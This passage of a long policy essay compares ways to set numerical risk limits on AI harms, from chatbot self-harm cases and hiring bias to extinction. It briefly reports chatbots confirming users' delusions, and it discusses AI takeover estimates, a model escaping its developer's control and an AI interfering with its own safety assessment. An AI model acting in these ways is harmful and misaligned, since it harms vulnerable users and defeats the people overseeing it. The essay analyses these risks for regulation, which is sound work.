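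Counting bad answers may also miss the harm, because every answer could look harmless while the conversations as a whole lead someone towards a crisis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger usually builds up over days or weeks rather than appearing at a single tipping point. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the system keeps short notes about earlier warning signs and uses them in later conversations. In internal tests, this improved safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. A limit for this kind of harm should therefore apply to each user over months rather than to each answer.

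### Unequal error: hiring, care and lending

Discrimination is easier to measure because auditors can change one fact about a person and leave everything else the same. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models on 24,024 pairs of résumés each, with one applicant in each pair coded as Black and the other as White. The audit measures the callback gap:

callback gap = (pairs where only the White applicant succeeds − pairs where only the Black applicant succeeds) ÷ all pairs

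Suppose a language model assesses 24,000 matched pairs of applications, each with one White and one Black applicant. Only the White applicant succeeds in 600 pairs, and only the Black applicant in 360. The gap in success rates is 1 percentage point, but the two applicants get different answers in 960 pairs, or 4 per cent. A regulator who wants to limit the probability of discrimination has to choose between these figures. The 1-point gap measures the net disadvantage to one group. The 4 per cent figure is closer to the chance that race affects somebody's application, although some of the differences may be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently twice.

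A paired audit can prove causation, which the self-harm studies do not, but only for the test it uses. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) finds that the choice of test can affect the results as much as the demographic bias itself. A limit on the callback gap would therefore have to specify the test as well, much as the Dutch authorities prescribed one software package for calculating risks around factories.

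Medical studies use the same method. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* analysed 136,000 responses from ten models and found that the odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for a control group. If the models recommended an assessment for 20 per cent of the control group, they would recommend one for about 29 per cent of the Black homeless patients.

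These results show unequal treatment but not which patients got the wrong advice. The models may have sent too many homeless patients for assessment or too few of the others. To calculate a failure probability for each group, an analyst needs to know the right answer in each case. Without those answers, a regulator can limit only the difference between groups.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 in the outcomes of two groups typically indicates little disparity. The lower end matches the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American regulators have used in hiring since 1978. But the result depends on which outcome the regulator counts. If a bank approves 98 per cent of loan applications from one group and 96 per cent from another, the ratio of approvals is 0.98, well inside the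 range, but the ratio of refusals is 2. When errors are rare, a regulator should compare error rates, because comparing success rates will hide almost any disparity. Raman and colleagues also warn that the ratio means little unless auditors check combinations of characteristics, since a system could treat women and Black applicants fairly on average but not Black women.

### Gradual change without a failure

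Loss of trust, growing dependence and the displacement of workers have no single moment of failure. The best evidence on dependence comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. In 0.076 per cent of them, the chatbot had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of these.

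The researchers distinguish this potential from actual harm. They found signs that users had adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so. The severe cases are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers mainly checked that the classifier came within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, so a company that relied on complaints would miss much of the problem.

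A regulator could limit the share of such conversations, but that share is only a warning sign of harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and found that people who rely heavily on chatbots for thinking tend to perform worse on cognitive and academic measures, and that people who become emotionally dependent on them tend to have more mental health symptoms. These are correlations, which may arise because lonely or struggling people are more likely to turn to a chatbot.

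Nobody has proposed a usable numerical limit for broader social changes such as loss of trust or widespread job losses. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, list damage to societal trust among the factors that can make harm severe, and advise developers to set limits on the risk they will tolerate. Raman and colleagues propose a threshold for systems that could displace "a substantial number of jobs" and, without measures such as a basic income, leave large groups in poverty, but they don't specify how many jobs count as substantial.

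A failure probability is the wrong tool for limiting job losses. An AI system replaces clerks because it works, and making it more reliable could put more clerks out of work. Governments can slow the change or compensate the people who lose by it, but engineers cannot make job losses less likely through the system's design.

### Limits on dose, and the danger in an average

Safety regulators already deal with harms that are hard to trace to one event. A worker who breathes solvent fumes for 20 years may fall ill long afterwards, and nobody can say which day's exposure caused the illness. Regulators therefore limit the concentration of fumes in the air.

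HSE described two kinds of limit in 2001. Where a substance seemed harmless below some level, scientists looked for the highest dose with no observed ill effect and divided it by a safety factor. If the highest harmless concentration in tests was 50 milligrams per cubic metre, a factor of ten would give a limit of 5. Where they could not identify a safe level, the regulator set a maximum at what was reasonably practicable in the activity hardest to control, and employers had to go lower if they reasonably could. Britain merged the two kinds in 2005. HSE acknowledged that none of these limits matched its figures for the risk of death, because scientists could rarely convert a dose into a probability of harm, though they could for chrysotile asbestos.

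Since a 1989 rule on benzene, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 as the highest acceptable for the person most exposed to a source of cancer-causing air pollution, assuming 70 years of exposure. It then considers costs and other factors while trying to bring the risk down to 1 in a million or less for as many people as possible. Spread over 70 years, these figures are about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 70 million per year. Even the lower risk would mean about 14 cancers a year among a billion people, so the EPA also considers the total number of cases it expects.

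The EPA uses evidence from animals and heavily exposed workers to estimate how cancer risk rises with dose, so it does not have to prove which factory caused a particular resident's cancer. A comparable rule for AI might limit how many hours a day a child can spend with a companion chatbot. Hours would be easy to measure, but research has not yet established how harm rises with use, or whether hours matter more than what the chatbot says.

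A low average can also hide a high risk to a small group, as HSE illustrates with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about 1 person in 1,510,000 per year in Great Britain, below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. If 1 per cent of the population had suffered half the deaths, their risk would have been about 1 in 30,000, while everybody else's was about 1 in 3 million. Despite the low average, HSE took enforcement action against landlords and publicised annual checks.

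### A cap on total harm

The most direct response to 1,000 scattered deaths is to limit the total. The Dutch formula for national risk can do this. It adds three standard deviations to the average yearly death toll and limits the sum to 100 for an activity with a policy factor of 1, such as driving a car. For separate, independent deaths, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average. The table applies the formula to the faulty car.

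| Cars sold | Average deaths per year | Average plus three standard deviations | Within the limit of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 1 million | 10 | 19.5 | Yes |
| 7 million | 70 | 95 | Yes |
| 10 million | 100 | 130 | No |

The cap can rule out a danger that a limit on individual risk would allow. If all 17 million people in the Netherlands used the chatbot, it would cause 17 deaths a year on average, and the formula would give about 29. This is within the limit for driving but almost three times the limit of 10 for floods. Each person's risk would be well within the individual limits for both driving and floods.

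But a cap on total harm penalises popular products. The maker of the car would have to stop selling it after about 7.4 million sales, and the next customer might buy a more dangerous model instead. The total also has to cover every company offering the same kind of service. Otherwise, ten companies whose chatbots have 100 million users each could together cause the same 1,000 deaths while each reported only 100. The cap works better as a trigger for investigation than as a ban, because when the total is high, even a small improvement in safety would save many people.

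### A ceiling for the worst-off group

The gas example supports a limit on the risk to the people in most danger. If all 1,000 deaths in the chatbot example occurred among the 0.15 per cent of users who show signs of suicidal planning, each of those 1.5 million people would have a 1 in 1,500 chance of dying because of the chatbot. That would be nearly seven times HSE's limit for the public, although the average risk across all users is a hundredth of that limit.

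The result depends heavily on how the regulator defines the group. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is a weekly figure, and different people will be in crisis at different times of the year. If ten times as many people belong to the group over a year, the risk falls to 1 in 15,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. A critic could instead narrow the group until it contained almost nobody except the victims. Small groups also provide little evidence. If 500 people use a system for a year and none comes to harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent on the risk, which is 60 times too high to show compliance.

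Finding vulnerable users is difficult too. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of users in a suicidal crisis and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. If 150 of 100,000 users were in crisis, it would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag almost 1,000. This error rate may be acceptable if flagged users are shown a message about a helpline, but much less so if the company calls the police. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by defining the groups in advance, using characteristics such as age that don't require a company to diagnose its users.

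### Costs against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis handles scale well because a safeguard's value rises with the number of people it protects. Suppose a change to the chatbot would prevent 100 of the 1,000 deaths. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per prevented fatality, the change is worth £100 million a year. The factor of two for low risks to the public raises the justified cost to £200 million, which is only 20 pence per user but enough to fund a lot of engineering.

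This method can also count the people a technology helps. HSE points out that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more lives, for example by powering lifts and life-support machines. Taking a chatbot away from a lonely patient could also do harm, which neither a cap nor a ceiling takes into account.

The analyst has to know how many deaths the change would prevent, which again means establishing cause. This is slightly easier here because nobody has to explain any individual death. A company could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves. Deaths are too rare for such a trial to detect a difference, so the company would have to measure something more common, such as how often users in distress contact a helpline, and then estimate the effect on deaths.

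A more serious objection is that some harms, unlike lost wages, have no accepted price. One example is a nationwide loss of trust in what people read. An analysis that only adds up gains and losses could also justify a hiring system that rejects 1,000 people because of their race, if the system saved employers enough money.

### Rights that nobody may trade

A rights-based rule would rule out that trade-off. It is the strongest criterion for cases of discrimination, where the wrong lies partly in how a system treats someone and not only in what the person loses. It is also useful where one user's gain could hide another's injury.

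The EU's AI Act follows this approach for only some uses. It bans certain practices, including social scoring and exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. For high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, it requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand.

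The Act gives no figure for acceptable residual risk, so the provider makes the first judgement, as a British plant operator does. Allowing some risk is realistic, because any system that sorts millions of people will sometimes be wrong, and a rule that allowed no risk to a fundamental right would ban it. But the Act lets a company decide how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable in a product it wants to sell.

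A right to equal treatment also needs a definition of equality. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in a high-risk band, where exactly half the applicants from each group would fail to repay. Everyone outside the band would repay. The band contains 20 of the 100 applicants from group A and 40 of the 100 from group B. The lender therefore wrongly refuses 10 of the 90 reliable borrowers in group A (11 per cent) and 20 of the 80 in group B (25 per cent). Being in the band indicates the same risk for both groups, yet reliable borrowers in group B are more than twice as likely to be refused. When groups differ in how often they repay, a lender generally cannot equalise both the meaning of its scores and its error rates, and calling equality a right does not determine which of the two matters more.

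Rights are easier to apply to what a company does than to how often its system fails. A law could forbid an employer to keep using a system after an audit has found an unexplained gap, and could entitle rejected applicants to a review. It may even be easier to prove that race caused a rejection than it is with a human recruiter, because the company can run the same application again with only the applicant's race changed. The company would have to repeat the test several times to allow for random variation, and check for details, such as a postcode, that reveal race indirectly. Applicants can't run these tests without access to the system.

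## Setting limits on catastrophe and human extinction

HSE and the Dutch government wrote their limits for accidents that might kill dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. Some AI researchers worry about an accident that would kill everybody. Neither authority has said how unlikely such an event should be, so applying their limits to it means extending them far beyond the accidents they were written for.

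### From 50 deaths to 8.2 billion

If a failure would kill everybody, each person's probability of death given failure is 1, so the acceptable failure probability equals the limit on one person's risk of death. That limit is 1 in 10,000 per year for the British public and 1 in a million per year for somebody living near a Dutch factory.

The limits on large accidents give far smaller numbers. HSE tolerates accidents that kill 50 or more people up to once in 5,000 years. If the tolerable frequency keeps falling in proportion to the number of deaths (a slope of 1), the limit for 8.2 billion deaths is:

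1/5,000 × 50 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² per year

That is once in about 820 billion years, or 60 times the age of the universe. The old Dutch line, with its slope of 2, gives:

0.001 ÷ (8.2 billion)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per year

| Rule, extended to 8.2 billion deaths | Highest yearly probability | Average deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
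| Dutch limit for one resident near industry | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, slope 1 | About 1 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Old Dutch line, slope 2 | About 1.5 in 10²³ | About 10⁻¹³ |

Neither HSE nor the Dutch government has ever endorsed any of these figures for extinction, and HSE warns that its 50-death criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam.

The figures differ so much because a limit on individual risk does not depend on how many other people die. HSE's line divides the limit by the number of deaths, and the Dutch line divides it by the square of that number. For the accidents that regulators normally consider, the slope matters only moderately. If the line is extended from 50 deaths to 500, a slope of 1.2 instead of 1 makes the limit 1.6 times stricter. If it is extended to 8.2 billion deaths, the same change makes the limit 44 times stricter, and a slope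 of 2 makes it 164 million times stricter. The Dutch figure for extinction therefore depends almost entirely on a slope that officials chose for LPG filling stations.

### What the limits take for granted

A limit of once in 5,000 years describes an average over many plants and years. A country with hundreds of plants will have some accidents, and it can compare the death toll with what it expected. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to make the comparison. A risk-neutral slope of 1 is reasonable for comparing losses that a society survives, but much less reasonable when the society itself is lost.

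The limits also rely on the assumption that survivors will learn, as the Dutch did after the explosion at Beek and the flood of 1953. After an ordinary disaster, people can find the cause, rebuild and change the rules, which makes another accident less likely.

An FN curve counts only the people an accident kills. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters, so anyone who writes a rule that leaves it out is taking one side of that disagreement.

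A limit on one person's risk also fails to distinguish separate deaths from human extinction. If 820,000 people die in separate accidents every year, each person's annual risk is about 1 in 10,000. That risk would be the same if there were instead a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone died together, but humanity would then have about a 1 in 100 chance of extinction per century.

A limit on extinction risk would also have to cover all developers together. If 20 companies were each allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year and all reached that limit, the total risk would be about 1 in 500 per year.

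All of these omissions are reasons to set a limit stricter than 1 in 10,000 per year. That figure is best read as the most lenient limit British practice could support, unless the benefits of AI justify an exception.

### Bombs, colliders and Martian dust

Physicists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb could set off a chain reaction that would burn the atmosphere or the oceans. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts an interview, published in 1959, between the novelist Pearl Buck and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly said that he had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculation had come out slightly lower. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July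 1945.

The technical analysis contains no such probability. It argues from established physics that it is unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so he probably considered three in a million roughly the highest risk he would accept to develop the bomb during the war. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The public learned of this limit 14 years after the test.

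The next serious debate concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York. Some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also calculated upper bounds on the risk, using the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars.

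One group's main bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and the group wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth over that time. The other group said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. These were upper bounds, so the true risk may well have been zero. Still, both cases show that excellent physicists can misjudge how small a risk of extinction needs to be.

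Kent multiplied the probabilities by the 6 billion people then alive. A bound of 2 in 100 million allows 120 expected deaths, and he argued that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's safety panel called this multiplication "absurd". That criticism seems unjustified, since the same arithmetic is routine for chemical plants.

Kent then derived a limit from existing British guidelines on radioactive waste, which did not accept a chance of more than one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaling this in proportion to 6 billion deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If humanity could last another billion years at roughly its present size, extinction now would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, and the limit falls to 10⁻²². Even without counting future lives, his limit is about a thousand times stricter than the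 extension of HSE's 50-death criterion. Both start from British safety rules and weight every death equally, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of rule.

People at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a more lenient proposal, the "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk lower than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so if one impact in ten caused our extinction, the limit would be one in a billion per year. Kent replied that nearly everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. His reply is convincing, because an unavoidable natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

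Rules for bringing samples back from Mars limit the chance of a release, which would come before any harm. In 2012 a study group of the European Science Foundation recommended that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle, above a very small size, should be less than one in a million. Engineers can work towards such a limit by testing seals and adding backups, without estimating how likely it is that Mars has life or that such life could harm anything on Earth. A similar rule for AI would limit the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, whatever it might do next. This rule would be harder to satisfy because a model, unlike a sample container, might search for ways to escape.

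### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose that a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not adopt this figure, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

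If an analysis reports a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, then the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

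One of the collider analyses needed about 30 steps to reach its bound. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it reported. After the collider had run for five years, critics found a real gap. They noted that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. A corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

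An error in a risk estimate of one in a billion matters mainly if the true risk is higher, because the risk can fall by only one in a billion but can rise enormously. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause a disaster. They also allow for errors in their own argument. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the risk still rises to about one in 10 million.

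The best protection against a flawed safety argument is to have several independent ones. A later analysis of whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes gave three. The first was that such black holes should evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate should keep an electric charge, in which case we would already have seen the danger from natural ones. The third was that, even if both of these arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion, provided that no single misunderstanding could defeat them all.

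This makes the extended limits almost useless as tests for approving AI systems. If a safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it could meet HSE's limit only if the chance of extinction given a flaw were below 1 in 820 million. Nobody could justify such a claim about an AI system. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist who worked on collider safety spoke of probabilities that low.

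The chance of a flaw in the analysis matters much less when the estimated risk is large. If an analyst puts a risk at 10 per cent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly changes the result. A developer who reports a tiny risk of extinction therefore needs much stronger evidence than somebody who reports a substantial one. The higher estimate may still be wrong, because the expert who gave it may have judged badly.

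### Weighing extinction against prosperity

None of these limits accounts for what people would gain from AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts those gains and the risk of extinction into one model. Jones, an economist at Stanford, says he made up the risk figures and presents the model as a way to see which assumptions matter.

Suppose that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent for each year that society uses it, but that each year also brings a fixed chance of killing everybody. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Society should continue as long as:

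yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) ≤ growth rate

With a 1 per cent risk, the left side is 6 per cent, less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should continue. The left side rises to 12 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent, and society should stop immediately.

At a 1 per cent risk, society should eventually stop using AI. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when a year of life, now worth six years of consumption, is worth ten. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

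| Value of extra consumption | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility): each doubling adds the same benefit | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2: each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| γ = 3: each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If they are more risk-averse, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, they should accept only a 4 per cent chance for the same gain. Economists use both assumptions, but the acceptable risk is about eight times higher under the first.

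Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society takes the whole risk when it adopts AI. The next table shows the highest risk worth taking. A "singularity" here means that consumption immediately becomes infinite. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
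|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because the benefit of consumption has an upper limit. Longer lives justify far more risk, because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. With γ at 2 and a singularity, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI extends them, because many future generations would also live longer.

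In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die of age or disease. If someone with 40 years left could expect 1,000 years after a success, even a 95 per cent chance of immediate death would raise their average remaining life to 50 years.

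The best reply to these calculations is that they compare using AI now with not using it at all, when people could also wait until it is safer. Jones assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year and that AI might halve this. An extra 0.5 per cent of the population would then die during a year's delay. Leaving aside lost income, waiting would still save more of the people now alive if the year reduced the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still fall, and Bostrom's paper includes progress on safety in its models. Under many of the assumptions it tests, the best strategy still involves moving quickly at some stage, so the dispute is partly about how much safer a delay would make AI.

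Another objection is that the models omit some of people's reasons for avoiding extinction. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to a stricter limit. One reason to see extinction as worse, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people who care about their families can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but not for extinction. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic argued that a count of life-years omits values that ordinary people hold, such as wanting the world not to end.

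Even the lowest figure in the second table, 1.9 per cent, equals about 190 years of exposure at HSE's limit for the public. The model's acceptable risks range from 1.9 to 95 per cent, so it can't be used to set a limit. It is more useful for showing what a supporter of rapid development has to believe, usually either that extra wealth keeps its value or that AI will greatly extend lives.

Cost-benefit analysis also supports substantial spending on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the $10 million that American agencies assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. After allowing for uncertainty about whether the money would work, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income each year is justified in most scenarios, even if the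 welfare of future generations is given no weight. In his central case the figure is 15.8 per cent. As under ALARP, a risk should still be reduced after it has been accepted.

### No laxer than a reactor or an airliner

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that AI developers should have to show a regulator that their systems are safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. He also argues that the acceptable probability of extinction should be much lower than that of a meltdown. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students have proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of very powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton because the Manhattan Project, which he helped lead, examined the danger of the first atomic bomb test before carrying it out.

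This position assumes only that a risk of killing everybody should be no higher than the risk society accepts of killing some people, so it doesn't depend on the slope of a line. The Cambridge philosopher Price (2023) states the principle behind it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

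Nuclear regulators use similar figures. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online collection of such limits, lists targets for a large release of radioactivity ranging from 1 in 100,000 per plant per year in the United States and Japan to 1 in 10 million in France and Russia. An extinction risk of 1 in 10 million per year would still mean 820 expected deaths a year, so that limit is a minimum standard.

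Price's bound is per flight, so applying it to AI requires deciding what counts as a flight. If each release of a frontier model counts as one and companies release 50 a year, the bound works out to 1 in 200,000 per year. If each request counts as one, a service that handles a billion requests a day could cause 100 catastrophes a day and still comply. A yearly limit for all developers combined avoids this problem.

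Price considers the objection that a principle like this could stop almost anything, because people can always imagine a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He also recalls the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The Shuttle programme lost two craft in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

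A stronger objection is that the standard amounts to a ban. Nobody can yet show that a trained model meets such a strict limit, so even a safe system would fail. If AI would otherwise have cured diseases, the ban would lead to deaths.

That describes the effect correctly, but it does not show that the standard is wrong. A company that cannot show that its reactor is safe may not run it, and people generally accept that rule. The case for an exception would be much stronger if humanity needed superintelligence to survive some other danger, but *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* denies that it does. The same collection also warns that a regulator who demands a very low failure probability may receive a fake estimate backed by clever experiments. An official limit should therefore come with requirements that inspectors can check directly, such as independent safeguards.

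### When no estimate is good enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Collman, Rogero and Brewer explain part of the reasoning in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which belongs to a MIRI series whose authors express their own views. They believe that if anyone creates superintelligence with today's understanding, "the most likely outcome is disaster", and that nobody needs a detailed risk assessment to see this.

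They compare developing AI to walking into a minefield. A company can avoid the mines it detects and improve its detectors, but it also has to allow for mines it cannot yet detect. Collman and colleagues found that five companies' safety frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 dealt mostly with known dangers and hardly addressed unknown ones. An AI system may also interfere with its own assessment, which a bridge or a reactor cannot do. If a system searches for weaknesses, a defence that covers 99 per cent of them may fail almost every time.

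They don't object to numbers as such. They want companies to publish their estimates of the risk that remains after all safeguards, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to say how much risk they consider acceptable. They expect these estimates to fail under scrutiny. They think an estimate made with today's knowledge can expose a company's reasoning but can't justify going ahead.

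HSE assumes that a highly uncertain event will happen, and this convention partly supports them. Applying it to extinction would put AI in the region where a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits.

But a rule that accepts no estimate gives no way to decide when the halt should end. Understanding will improve gradually, and at some point somebody will have to decide that the remaining risk is low enough, which requires a threshold. A halt also has risks. A country might break the agreement in secret, and people will die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Price argues that whenever doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities because they have nothing better. This is a serious difficulty for a permanent refusal but less so for a temporary halt, since a government can reasonably stop a project before working out exactly what would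 allow it to resume.

### What the experts expect

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave one of the most alarming recent estimates of the risk of an AI takeover. He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led AI safety at a US government institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of a takeover within three years was high, and that it was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He was speaking for himself, not OpenAI.

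His two statements are consistent, since a 50 per cent risk over three years is about 21 per cent per year. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but it would not necessarily cause human extinction.

Other researchers are less pessimistic on average, though few dismiss the danger. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, in which more than 2,500 authors at leading AI venues gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent for the existential risk from AI, depending on the wording of the question. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites survey results in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of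 an outcome as bad as extinction.

The table sets Christiano's estimate beside several limits, on the pessimistic assumption that a takeover would kill everybody.

| Limit | Highest acceptable risk | How a 10% risk in one year compares |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1,000 times too high |
| Strictest nuclear target for a large release | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 million times too high |
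| HSE's 50-death criterion, extended | About 1 in a trillion per year | About 80 billion times too high |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9%, once | About twice too high |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth and longer lives | 29%, once | Within the limit |

If a takeover killed only one person in ten, each person's risk would be 1 per cent, still 100 times HSE's limit. The risk would be within the limit only if a takeover killed no more than 1 person in 1,000. If the survey's 5 per cent is the chance of extinction over the next century, spread evenly, the risk is about 1 in 2,000 per year, five times HSE's limit.

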